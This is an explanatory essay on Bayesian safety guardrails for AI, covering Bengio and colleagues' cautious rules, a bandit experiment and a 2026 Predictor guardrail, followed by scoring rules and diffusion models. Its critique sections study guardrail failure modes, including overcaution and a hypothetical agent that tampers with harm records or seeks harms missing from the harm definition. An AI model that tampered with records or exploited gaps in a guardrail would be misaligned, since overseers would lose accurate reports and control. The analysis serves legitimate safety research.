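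With independent data, and theories that all predict different observations, the true theory's weight tends to one. From some point on, it is always larger than any rival's. The cautious rule for this case finds the theory with the largest product of posterior weight w and risk h, and compares that theory's risk with the owner's limit. If w* and h* belong to the true theory and w′ and h′ to the cautious one, then

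w*h′ ≥ w′h′ ≥ w*h*

The first inequality holds because the true theory has the largest weight, and the second because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by w* gives h′ ≥ h*, so the risk the rule uses is at least the true risk.

The theorem gives no date by which the true theory will have the most weight, so an owner can't tell when the bound has started to hold. It also excludes theories that predict the same observations but disagree about harm. The two theories about grip strength were an example, since both predicted that gentle grips would never break a cup. Suppose the false theory has 80% of the weight and predicts a 30% risk, while the true theory has 20% and predicts 90%. Multiplying weight by risk gives 24% and 18%, so the rule uses the false theory's 30%, and more data of the same kind will never correct it.

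The rule can also reject the safer of two actions. Suppose theory 1 has a weight of 99% and theory 2 has a weight of 1%. Theory 1 gives action A a 0.5% risk of harm and action B a 0.1% risk, while theory 2 gives both actions a 20% risk. For action A, theory 1 has the larger product of weight and risk, so the rule uses 0.5% and allows the action under a 1% limit. For action B, theory 2 has the larger product, so the rule uses 20% and rejects the action.

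### Dependent data

A robot's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they aren't independent. The true theory's weight may then never approach one, but it is unlikely to fall very far.

The reason is that 1/w*, the inverse of the true theory's weight, never rises on average. If the two theories about dropped cups start with equal weight, 1/w* is 2. After a crack, w* is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), so 1/w* rises to 3. After an intact cup, w* is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), so 1/w* falls to 1.89. Cracks happen 10% of the time, so the average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.89, which is still 2. Bengio and colleagues prove that the average never rises for any number of theories, however the observations depend on each other.

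A 1939 result by Jean Ville then limits how high 1/w* can go. If a positive quantity never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. In the paper's analogy, if a share had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its current price, you could make money on average by buying it and selling at that point, so its price would be rising on average. The true theory's weight therefore has at least a 1 − δ chance of never falling below δ times its prior weight.

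The cautious rule for dependent data ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each theory that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. It rejects an action if any kept theory gives a risk above the limit. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the true theory is always in the kept set. The set doesn't depend on the action under consideration, so the bound covers every action at every time, even if an agent searches for unusual actions, provided that the weights and risks are exact.

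### Three theories about a kitchen

Suppose a robot wants to carry a hot pan through a kitchen, and its owner tolerates a 1% risk of a burn. Three theories started with equal weight and now stand as follows:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Risk | Weight × risk | Share of weight at or above this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People keep clear | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% | 100% |
| People sometimes step back | 8% | 0.5% | 0.04% | 8.2% |
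| Children run through | 2% | 20% | 0.40% | 2.0% |

The posterior average is the sum of the products, 0.53%, so a guardrail that uses it allows the action. The rule for independent data picks the third theory, which has the largest product, and rejects the action because the risk under that theory is 20%. With δ = 5%, the rule for dependent data requires α to be less than 5% × 1/3, or 1.67%. Setting α to 1.5% keeps all three theories, so this rule also rejects the action. With α = 5%, it would drop the third theory and allow the action, but the guarantee would hold with a probability of only about 85%.

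Whether the owner should prefer the average depends on what the limit is for. An owner who wants at most a 1% chance of a burn, given everything known so far, can accept the average risk of 0.53%. The cautious rules are meant to keep the risk below 1% under whichever theory is true, so they forbid the action even if people do keep clear and the risk is 0.1%.

Neither cautious rule needs the posterior's normalizing constant to compare theories. Doubling every weight in the table would not change which product is largest or any of the shares, so a program can use prior × likelihood directly, or the matching energies with β = 1. The posterior average does require the total weight of all the theories.

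Even the cautious rules need absolute probabilities for other steps. The guardrail compares each theory's risk with a fixed limit of 1%, and choosing α requires a lower bound on the true theory's prior weight. Each theory's predictions must also be normalized, since otherwise a theory could gain weight by giving every possible observation a high score. This is why a world model with an unknown partition function can't be compared fairly with other theories.

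### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. This agent has ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features that it can see. An option's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each actual reward is that average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely.

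The bandit "explodes" and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a threshold, set at the average reward expected from the best option. This imitates a conflict between profit and safety, because the agent favours options with high expected rewards. An episode also ends after 25 choices or if the guardrail rejects every option. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and tried several risk limits.

| Risk the guardrail compares with the limit | Result |
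|---|---|
| Risk under the true list, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost no explosions at strict limits, but many at a 10% limit |
| Posterior average | No explosions at strict limits, but frequent ones at looser limits |
| Risk under the theory with the largest weight × risk | Very cautious, although the data aren't independent |
| Highest risk in the set, α near 0 | Almost every action rejected, with few explosions and little reward |
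| Highest risk in the set, α near 1 | Few actions rejected and frequent explosions |

A 10% limit on the risk of each choice gives weak protection over a whole episode. If every choice carried exactly that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 choices would be 93%, which is why even knowing the true list didn't help much.

For moderate values of α, the set-based rule performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The experiment draws the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior, which favours the average by making it calibrated over many episodes. A test with a badly chosen prior would better measure how much caution helps.

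The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. If α is above about 0.001, there is no guarantee, however well the rule performs. In a separate run without rejections, the rule overestimated the risk more often than the theorem requires. But for large α, it usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50% chance of exploding, the ones a guardrail most needs to catch.

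The researchers report how much reward was lost to caution, not how many safe actions were refused. At low α the loss was large even with a loose limit, because the highest estimate in a large set tends to be far above the true risk.

### The 2026 guardrail

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead limit how much an answer may raise the log-odds of harm, H. Their guardrail withholds the answer if

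logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | no prediction) ≥ the limit

where logit means log-odds and Q is the Predictor's estimate. This guardrail relies on the average over theories, so the bound from the cautious rules doesn't apply to it. In the kitchen, a perfect Predictor would report a risk of 0.53%.

A limit on the change in log-odds also doesn't limit the probability of harm itself. With a limit of 0.69, which corresponds to doubling the odds, the system would release an answer that raises the risk from 10% to 15% (a log-odds increase of 0.46) but withhold one that raises it from one in a million to three in a million (an increase of 1.10). An owner who cares about the number of people harmed would probably reverse both decisions. The comparison assumes that silence is the safer choice, and the paper calls for a separate analysis where it isn't.

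Small increases can also add up. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds by 0.01 and the effects add, the total increase is 10, which raises a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. The paper therefore sets a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase over the whole deployment. Designers have to check or assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior stays within A_safe.

### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

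The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than A_safe, as judged by the exact posterior. Its main theorem bounds the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The two factors are defined by sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

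Suppose there are two bands. One in 100 million random Predictors is dangerous in the first and three in 100 million in the second, and training multiplies either share by at most 10. If training ends in the first band 60% of the time, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.4 × 3 × 10⁻⁷, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The theorem uses the worst band throughout and gives 3 × 10⁻⁷. The proof consists of this weighted average, so the theorem is useful only to the extent that the dangerous share and the training multiplier are small.

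Nobody has measured either number, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. A random network almost never predicts well, so sampling random networks provides hardly any examples from the low-loss bands where training is supposed to end. Measuring C_bad would also require judging whether each of many trained Predictors is dangerous, and each judgment requires the exact posterior probability of harm over that Predictor's whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors, but note that such a search can refute a claim that they are rare but can't confirm it.

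The argument for expecting R_shell to be small is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

But the errors may well have a common cause. If 1% of Predictors consistently underestimate the effects of flattery, that bias could lead the same 1% to make all 10,000 errors. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and according to the paper's appendix, the argument can fail if the changes to the Predictor that cause harm-relevant errors hardly affect its loss.

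The argument for a small C_bad is that training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so nothing directly favours dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident. If underestimating the effects of flattery happened to correlate with features that make a network easy to train, C_bad could be large. With R_shell at one in a million and C_bad at 100,000, the bound would be 10%.

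LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. Whether a Predictor is dangerous is also defined by the posterior, so a Predictor that causes harm can still count as safe if the posterior misses the hazard.

### Do the conditions assume what they should prove?

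A short online critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the oracle theorems are circular. They assume that the set contains a true theory, but checking this would mean checking that the system can model the world well enough to predict harm, which is much of what a safety guarantee was supposed to establish. A theorem helps only if its premises are easier to check than its conclusion. That is true in the bandit, because the researchers wrote down all 1,024 theories, but nobody can write down every theory for a robot in a city.

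If none of the theories is true, their weights may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one that heads comes up 60% of the time and another that it comes up 40% of the time. The odds between them depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. After 10,000 tosses this difference is typically about 100, which puts almost all the weight on one false theory, and later the weight will shift to the other. The critique goes too far in claiming that there is no approximate fallback, since with independent data the weight concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But the theory that best predicts ordinary observations may be badly wrong about harm.

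Including more theories makes the set more likely to contain a true one, but also makes the rule more cautious. If the true theory takes 100 bits to state and each bit halves the prior, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 4 × 10⁻³². Another theory might agree with the true one except in predicting that the robot's next action ends in disaster. If that exception takes 20 more bits to state, this theory has about a millionth of the true theory's weight, and no earlier observation can reduce that ratio. The theory would add only about 0.0001% to the average risk, but the set-based rule would keep it and reject the action.

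If the robot acted anyway and nothing went wrong, that would refute this theory but not another that predicts disaster one step later. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, but this would help only with actions similar to those demonstrated.

Records alone may not identify the correct causal model, as with the robot that always grips heavy cups harder, and *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises this as an objection to Bengio's plan. The set-based rule doesn't require identifying the correct model. If two causal models fit the records equally well and both are in the set, the rule uses the higher of their two risk estimates. The objection is stronger against the 2026 guardrail, which averages over the models.

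Harm also needs a usable definition. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when the system records harm, and the two fit the data equally well while the records are accurate. If an agent tampers with the records, the new data favour the second theory, under which unrecorded harm doesn't count. For small enough α, the set probably contains both theories until the first failure, so the guardrail can block the first act of tampering, provided that tampering is harm under the true theory.

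In the 2026 paper, people choose which event counts as harmful. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but they argue that an imperfect one is enough for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not the Predictor's training. This keeps the Predictor from learning to exploit the definition, but an agent whose actions the guardrail checks could still look for harms that the definition omits.

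The oracle theorems also assume exact weights and risks, which a trained network won't provide. In the kitchen example, if a network gave the third theory a weight of 1% instead of 2%, the rule with α = 1.5% would drop it and allow the action. The rule would also allow the action if the network kept the theory but estimated its risk at 0.5% instead of 20%. Neither error would change the network's average accuracy much, because burns are rare. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for such errors.

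## Can a model learn honest probabilities without computing the normalizing constant?

The logarithmic score rewards honest probabilities, but for an energy function it equals βF(x, y) + ln Z(x), so it requires the sum Z(x), which LeCun considers intractable. Several other scoring rules are also proper, meaning that honest reporting gives the best expected result, and they don't require Z. Training with them can determine the scale β and, in principle, the whole distribution. In practice, one of the best-known methods is almost unaffected by the probability of a disaster that looks very different from ordinary outcomes.

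### Matching slopes

Taking the logarithm of the Gibbs formula gives

ln P(y|x) = −βF(x, y) − ln Z(x)

Z(x) is a total over all possible answers, so it is the same for every y. If y is continuous, the last term therefore drops out when we ask how fast the log density changes with y:

∂ ln P(y|x)/∂y = −β ∂F(x, y)/∂y

Statisticians call this slope the score of the distribution, which is different from a scoring rule. A program can compute the score from β and the energy function alone.

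If two densities are positive everywhere and have the same slope everywhere, their logarithms differ by a constant. The constant must be zero, since both densities integrate to one. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, based a training method on this fact. Let ψ be the model's slope, p the density of the data and ψ_data its slope. Score matching minimizes

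J = ½ E[(ψ(y) − ψ_data(y))²]

where E is the average over the data. The difficulty is that ψ_data is unknown, because we have only samples. Multiplying out the square gives ½ψ², which depends only on the model, ½ψ_data², which training can't change, and the cross term −ψψ_data. Since ψ_data = p′/p, integration by parts removes the unknown slope from the cross term:

E[ψψ_data] = ∫ ψp′ dy = −∫ ψ′p dy = −E[ψ′]

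The objective becomes

J = E[ψ′(y) + ½ψ(y)²] + constant

The expression in brackets, evaluated at one observed outcome, is the Hyvärinen score, a scoring rule in which lower is better. If y has several dimensions, the program sums the expression over them.

Suppose F(y) = y²/2 and β is unknown, so the model is a bell curve around zero with variance 1/β. Then ψ = −βy and ψ′ = −β. If the average of y² in the data is v, the average Hyvärinen score is −β + ½β²v, which is lowest at β = 1/v. For v = 4, the best β is 0.25, with an average score of −0.125. Halving β raises the average to −0.094, and doubling it raises the average to 0. The term ½ψ² alone would favour β = 0, a flat distribution. The term ψ′ favours a sharp peak, as Z does in the logarithmic score. Hyvärinen shows that, for Gaussians, score matching gives the same estimate as maximum likelihood.

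The derivation requires that the density of the data and the slope of the model be differentiable, that both slopes have a finite mean square, and that the product pψ go to zero at the edges of the range of possible values. The last condition is easy to violate. Suppose y is the time until a machine breaks down, with density λe^(−λy) for y above zero. The slope is −λ everywhere, so the Hyvärinen score is ½λ², which is lowest at λ = 0. Training would therefore push λ toward 0 whatever the data, and the model would predict that the machine never breaks down. Integration by parts fails here because the density doesn't fall to zero at y = 0. Hyvärinen published a corrected version for such data in 2007.

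### Comparing an outcome with its neighbours

The Hyvärinen score belongs to a large family. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules*, studied rules for a single continuous quantity that depend on the stated density only at the observed outcome. (This Dawid is the statistician Philip Dawid, not LeCun's co-author.) If a rule may use only the height of the density there, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper one. If it may also use derivatives up to order m, new proper rules exist for every even m and for no odd m. None of the new rules requires Z. In one dimension, for example, the Hyvärinen score of a density q is

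q″(y)/q(y) − ½(q′(y)/q(y))²

and multiplying q by any constant leaves both ratios unchanged.

A rule can't take derivatives over yes-or-no facts or counts, but it can compare an outcome's probability with those of neighbouring outcomes. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) shows that some comparison of this kind is necessary, because no useful proper rule can use only the unnormalized probability of the observed outcome. Energy thresholds have a similar problem, because a single energy has no meaning on its own.

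In their fishing example, someone catches a fish at random, tags it, puts it back and repeats this 100 times. The catches include 80 different fish, of which 64 turn up only once. The number of fish never caught is unknown, so the distribution of catches per fish has to exclude zero, which makes its normalizing constant awkward. A rule that compares only neighbouring counts avoids the constant. It estimates the average number of catches per fish, including uncaught fish, by dividing the 36 catches of fish caught more than once by the 80 different fish caught, which gives 0.45. The lake would then hold about 100/0.45, or 222 fish. Maximum likelihood, which includes the constant, gives about 215 but has to be solved numerically.

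For a set of yes-or-no variables, the neighbours of an outcome are the outcomes that differ from it in one variable. Julian Besag's pseudo-likelihood, from the 1970s, multiplies the probabilities of each variable given all the others:

PL(y) = P(y₁ | the rest) · P(y₂ | the rest) · … · P(yₙ | the rest)

Each factor of the pseudo-likelihood compares two energies, so its partition function has just two terms. A ten-by-ten black-and-white picture needs 100 of these two-term sums instead of one sum with 2¹⁰⁰ terms. In 2005, Hyvärinen thought there was no sufficiently general proof that pseudo-likelihood estimates converge to the right answer. The 2012 result gives a reason to expect that they do. If every outcome has nonzero probability, the negative logarithm of the pseudo-likelihood is a strictly proper scoring rule, so estimates from independent examples will typically converge. Replacing the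 logarithmic score with the Brier score in each factor gives ratio matching, another of Hyvärinen's methods.

### Scoring samples

A model that generates possible futures may have no density that a program can evaluate. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) requires only samples. For a single number y it is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent samples from the forecast. The first term penalizes samples far from what happened, and the second gives credit for spread. The CRPS also equals the Brier score for the event "y is below this threshold", added up over all thresholds.

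At LeCun's fork, half the cars end up at −4 and half at +4. A forecast that gives each branch 50% has a CRPS of 4 − 2 = 2, whichever way the car goes. A single prediction of 0, where no car ends up, scores 4. Always predicting +4 also scores 4 on average, because it scores 0 half the time and 8 half the time. Lower scores are better, so the honest forecast beats both.

The energy score extends the CRPS to several dimensions by replacing absolute differences with distances between vectors. Its name comes from an analogy with energy in physics and is unrelated to an energy function F. The rule stays strictly proper if the distances are raised to any power between 0 and 2. At a power of exactly 2, the spread cancels and only the squared distance from the outcome to the forecast's mean remains. At the fork, the honest forecast then scores 32 − 16 = 16, the same as the single prediction of 0.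 The usual JEPA loss is this limiting case, where only a distribution's mean affects its score.

Two samples per observation are enough for an unbiased estimate of the energy score. *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* (2026) gives this as a reason the score suits turbulence models whose likelihood is intractable. *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition* (2026) reports that practitioners also often train with only two samples under the CRPS. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) replaces likelihood with a strictly proper scoring rule to train a language model with continuous outputs. These methods work for high-dimensional prediction, which weakens LeCun's claim that we may have to give up representing distributions.

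The choice of rule matters when several quantities interact. Suppose two cars are each equally likely to take the left or the right lane. Scoring each car separately with the CRPS can't distinguish a model in which the cars always take the same lane from one in which they never do, although only the first predicts collisions. Scoring both cars together with the energy score can distinguish the two models. In weather forecasting, the choice of rule may make little difference. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) trained the same network with the CRPS and with two kinds of energy score, and found no noticeable difference in skill outside the tropics.

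*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that proper scoring rules agree on the best forecast but can rank imperfect ones differently. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance, and one model gives it 0.01% while another gives it 2.5%. For two possible outcomes, the CRPS is the Brier score times the distance between them, so it ranks the first model higher, because that model is off by 0.99 percentage points instead of 1.5. The expected logarithmic penalty exceeds its minimum by 0.036 for the first model and 0.006 for the second, so the logarithmic score ranks the second higher. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 0.1% predicted chance of an accident would allow the action under the first model and block it under the second.

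### Learning Z from a contest with noise

Another approach is to treat ln Z as one more number to learn. This doesn't work with the logarithmic score alone, because training could lower the number without limit and so raise every "probability" at once. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, solved this by mixing the data with artificial examples from a known distribution N and training the model to tell them apart. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier gives an example y a probability of

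P(y) / (P(y) + N(y))

of being real. The model uses exp(−F(y) − k) in place of P(y), where k is the learned stand-in for ln Z. N is known, so the classifier can be right everywhere only if the model's probabilities have the right absolute size.

The robot's cup, for example, stays put with a probability of 0.705, slides with 0.259 and breaks with 0.035. If the noise picks each outcome a third of the time, a "stays put" is real with a probability of 0.705/(0.705 + 0.333), or 68%, and a "breaks" with a probability of about 10%. If k were too low by ln 2, the model would double its probabilities and give each "stays put" an 81% probability of being real. The classifier's logarithmic score would penalize this error.

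In simulations, Gutmann and Hyvärinen found that the method gave a better trade-off between computation and accuracy than score matching, contrastive divergence or maximum likelihood with a sampled Z. However, how much the model learns depends on the choice of noise. Random static is so unlike a photograph that a very crude energy function can tell them apart, and the model then has little more to learn. A world model would also need a value of k for every context x. If it learned these values well, its energies in fog and in daylight would be on the same scale.

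### Learning Z from a posterior

Bengio's GFlowNets also learn Z, but they start from a different kind of information. They have no samples from the target distribution. They have a function R that gives each object an unnormalized weight, and they learn to build objects step by step so that each one appears in proportion to its weight. The method in *Trajectory balance* (2022) trains the steps and Z together to satisfy

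Z · P_F(path) = R(h) · P_B(path | h)

Here h is the finished object and P_F is the product of the probabilities of the steps that built it. If an object can be built in several ways, P_B divides its weight among them. Otherwise P_B is 1. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides. Summed over all paths, the left side is Z, because the values of P_F sum to one, and the right side is the sum of all the weights. The equation can therefore hold on every path only if Z is correct.

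A Bayesian posterior comes in exactly this form. Bayes' rule first gives each theory a weight of prior × likelihood, and only then divides by the total, P(data). The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) notes that this total is rarely tractable, which is why GFlowNets suit Bayesian inference. Suppose three theories about the robot's cups have these weights:

| Theory | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
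|---|---|---|
| No limit on force | 0.03 | 50% |
| Cracks above 40 newtons | 0.02 | 33% |
| Cracks above 25 newtons | 0.01 | 17% |

The network first includes a limit with probability ½, then picks 40 newtons with probability ⅔. The equation holds for the last theory, since 0.06 × ½ × ⅓ = 0.01.

LeCun's and Bengio's programmes therefore both use an unnormalized function whose partition function is hard to compute. They differ in how the function's scale is set. Bayes' rule sets it for theories, while training sets it for an energy function, if anything does. A GFlowNet given badly scaled energies would learn to sample accurately from the wrong distribution.

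The network can also miss a theory altogether, which Bengio considers the serious danger. Suppose it almost never tries 25 newtons. It can still satisfy the equation on the other two paths, with Z = 0.05 and probabilities of 60% and 40%, and its observed loss will be zero. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a GFlowNet draws too many samples from a region it already approximates well and misrepresents others. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) adds that the correct distribution is guaranteed only at an exact optimum, which a network of limited size may not reach.

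### A disaster twenty units away

Score matching has a more surprising weakness. Let outcomes be ordinary with probability 1 − w, following a bell curve around −10, and disastrous with probability w, following one around +10. Both have a variance of 1. The slope of the log density is

ψ(y) = −(y + 10) + 20r(y), where r(y) = 1/(1 + ((1 − w)/w)e^(−20y))

and r(y) is the probability that an outcome at y belongs to the disastrous group. The weight w enters only through r, which is almost exactly 0 on the left and almost exactly 1 on the right, whatever w is.

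| Outcome, y | Slope if w = 0.001 | Slope if w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −5 | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| 0 | −9.98 | −8.00 |
| 0.2 | −9.16 | 6.97 |
| 0.5 | 8.63 | 9.49 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The slopes differ by more than 0.01 only between about −0.3 and 0.7. With w = 0.1, an outcome lands there about once in 10²¹ draws. If the true probability of disaster is 10%, a model that assigns it 0.1% has an expected Hyvärinen score about 3 × 10⁻²¹ worse than one that assigns it 10%. Ordinary computer arithmetic would lose this difference in rounding.

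The Hyvärinen score is still strictly proper, because only the true distribution has the lowest expected penalty. But the minimum is so flat that finding it would take an unrealistic amount of data. The relative depth of two valleys in an energy surface depends on the slopes all the way across the ridge between them, where there are no data. Counting would have been enough, since 1,000 disasters in 10,000 records clearly indicate a rate of about 10%, but score matching doesn't use the count.

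Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, proved that this happens for any pair of weights as the two groups move apart. They also found the reverse error, in which a model gives a weight of one half to a group of outcomes that never occurs in the data, with almost no penalty. Rules for discrete outcomes have the same problem. If every ten-by-ten picture is nearly all black or nearly all white, each pixel is easy to predict from the other 99, so the pseudo-likelihood provides very little information about how common the white pictures are. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) showed the effect for counts drawn from two well-separated groups.

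This is a serious defect in a safety system, because accidents often look very different from normal operation, with few cases in between.

### Reconnecting the two groups

An early workaround, in *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018), is to sort the data into clusters, fit a model to each, and weight each model by the number of examples in its cluster. Each cluster's total probability then matches its share of the data, provided that the clusters are easy to find.

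*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) gives a more general remedy that again uses classification. The method adds different amounts of noise to the data, learns an energy function for each amount, and trains the model to predict how much noise an example received. Suppose the heaviest noise turns both groups into one broad bell curve. For an example near +10, the odds that it is a nearly clean disaster rather than a heavily noised example are about 100 times higher if w is 0.1 than if it is 0.001. The classifier can't be accurate unless the energies reflect this difference. Classification alone doesn't determine the densities, because multiplying all of them by the same function of y doesn't change the classifier's predictions. OuYang and colleagues prove that when score matching is added, the true densities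 are the only optimum.

They tested this on a mixture of 40 Gaussians in 128 dimensions. The classification loss, which measures how well the energies at different noise levels agree, was 4.4 with the new method and 384 with score matching alone. In a chemistry test, they estimated the difference in free energy between a small molecule in a solvent and in a vacuum. A free-energy difference also sets the relative weight of harmful and safe futures. The reference value was 29.43, and adding classification to an existing method moved its estimate from 27.30 to 29.02. They acknowledge that their experiments were small and did not include large image models.

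OuYang and colleagues show that one plausible remedy, matching the rate at which the density changes as noise increases, is almost as insensitive to the weights as matching slopes. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves, for a simple regression model, that the training signal about the weights vanishes at any fixed noise level if the groups are far enough apart. Diffusion models train at many noise levels, some of which make the groups overlap. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can recover the weights.

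With little noise, slopes mostly describe where the data lie. *When Scores Learn Geometry* calculates that, for noise with standard deviation σ, information about the region that contains the data is stronger than information about frequencies within it by a factor of order 1/σ², or around 10,000 at σ = 0.01. Score matching with this little noise comes close to what LeCun wants an energy function to do, which is to distinguish possible outcomes from impossible ones.

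### Which losses reward an honest 10%?

In the same example, the true probability of disaster is 10%, and an otherwise perfect model assigns it 0.1%. The table compares the resulting increases in expected loss over an honest report. Because the units differ, the useful test is whether each increase is large enough for training to detect.

| Training loss | Increase from saying 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 0.37 |
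| Noise-contrastive estimation, with noise spread evenly from −20 to 20 | 0.32 |
| CRPS | 0.18 |
| Hyvärinen score, without added noise | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Squared distance to the nearer of two predictions, −10 and +10 | 0 |

The last row is the energy of a JEPA whose latent variable has one value for each group. Outcomes lie at an average squared distance of 1 from the centre of their own group, so the average energy is 1 whether disasters make up 10% of outcomes or 0.1%. Penalties such as SIGReg don't change this, because they contain no forecast. More data or computation wouldn't help, because an honest report and a dishonest one have exactly the same loss.

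LeCun could keep the abstract representation and change the loss. An engineer could train the encoder, freeze it, and then train a predictor to generate two samples of the next representation, using the energy score as the loss. Freezing the encoder would keep the target fixed, and the loss would push the predictor to produce disasters in 10% of its samples, provided that the encoder records them.

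Even the losses at the top of the table reward only agreement with the data, and Bengio wants more than that. If 1,000 records contain no disasters, a model that gives disasters zero probability gets the best possible logarithmic score and CRPS on those records. A Bayesian who started by treating every value of w as equally likely would instead report a probability of 1/1,002, or about 0.1%.

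## Do diffusion models offer a middle way?

Diffusion models generate images, video or weather by turning random noise into data in small steps. They are trained by score matching, so, like LeCun's energy functions, they don't need the partition function Z. But they also produce samples, so a program can generate many futures and estimate the probability of an accident from the fraction that contain one. This estimate is only useful if the model generates each kind of future about as often as it really happens. The best weather models come close, but current video models don't.

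### Learning to remove noise

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, set out the method in a general form. In its simplest version, a training program repeats three steps:

1. It takes an example x from the data, such as a photograph.
2. It picks a noise level σ and adds random noise with that standard deviation to every number in x, which gives a noisy version x̃.
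3. It adjusts a network, which receives x̃ and σ, so that the output comes closer to (x − x̃)/σ², which points back to the original.

Many originals could have produced the same x̃, so the network does best by pointing towards their average. That average gives the score of the noisy data, the slope of its log density, which equals (average original − x̃)/σ². The average is therefore useful here, even though an average of several futures makes a poor prediction.

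To generate a new example, the program starts from pure noise at the highest σ and takes many small steps in the direction the network gives, lowering σ each time. Suppose the data are the cars at LeCun's fork, half ending at −4 and half at +4. At the start, the average original is close to 0. For a sample at 2, the average is 1.85 when σ is 4 and 4.00 when σ is 1. The steps therefore point toward the divider only while the noise is heavy, and later toward one of the branches. The starting noise affects which branch a sample reaches, and about half the samples end up on each.

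### Why heavy noise reveals frequencies

Plain score matching could hardly distinguish a 10% chance of disaster from a 0.1% chance when ordinary outcomes were around −10, disasters were around +10, and there was no data in between.

Noise with σ = 10 widens each group from a standard deviation of 1 to about 10, so noisy data fill the gap between the groups. The penalty for assigning disasters a probability of 0.1% instead of 10% then rises from 3 × 10⁻²¹ to about 0.0008. Training programs usually multiply the loss at each noise level by σ², which raises the penalty to 0.08, large enough to learn from.

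With light noise the groups separate again, and the slopes carry almost no information about the groups' sizes. The heavy-noise steps therefore mostly determine how often the model generates a disaster, while the light-noise steps determine the fine detail, so a model can generate realistic disasters at the wrong rate.

### Likelihoods and energies

Song and colleagues also derive a deterministic equation, the probability flow, that has the same distribution at every noise level as the random process:

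dx/dσ = −σ · score(x, σ)

A program can follow this equation in either direction between noise and a picture. The density of pure noise is known, so the program can find a picture's density by following it up to the highest noise level and multiplying the density there by the factor by which the flow has stretched the space. This gives a normalized density without computing Z. For example, if the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the flow up to σ = 10 carries the point 2 to 20.1 and stretches the space by a factor of 10.05. The density at 20.1 is 0.0054, and multiplying by 10.05 gives 0.054, the correct density at 2.

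Calculating the stretching takes the most computation. Calculating it exactly for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels would require the slope of the network's output for each of 3,072 numbers at every step. Song and colleagues instead estimate the total from random directions, each taking about as much computation as one run of the network. On a standard set of such pictures, their best model needed 2.99 bits per number, a record at the time.

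A five-second clip of 121 frames at 1280 by 704 pixels contains 327 million numbers. Video models usually work on a compressed version, which reduces the computation, but then the density describes the compressed version rather than the clip itself. Developers also have little reason to compute the density, because generating video doesn't require it and the density of one exact clip isn't the probability of an event such as a crash.

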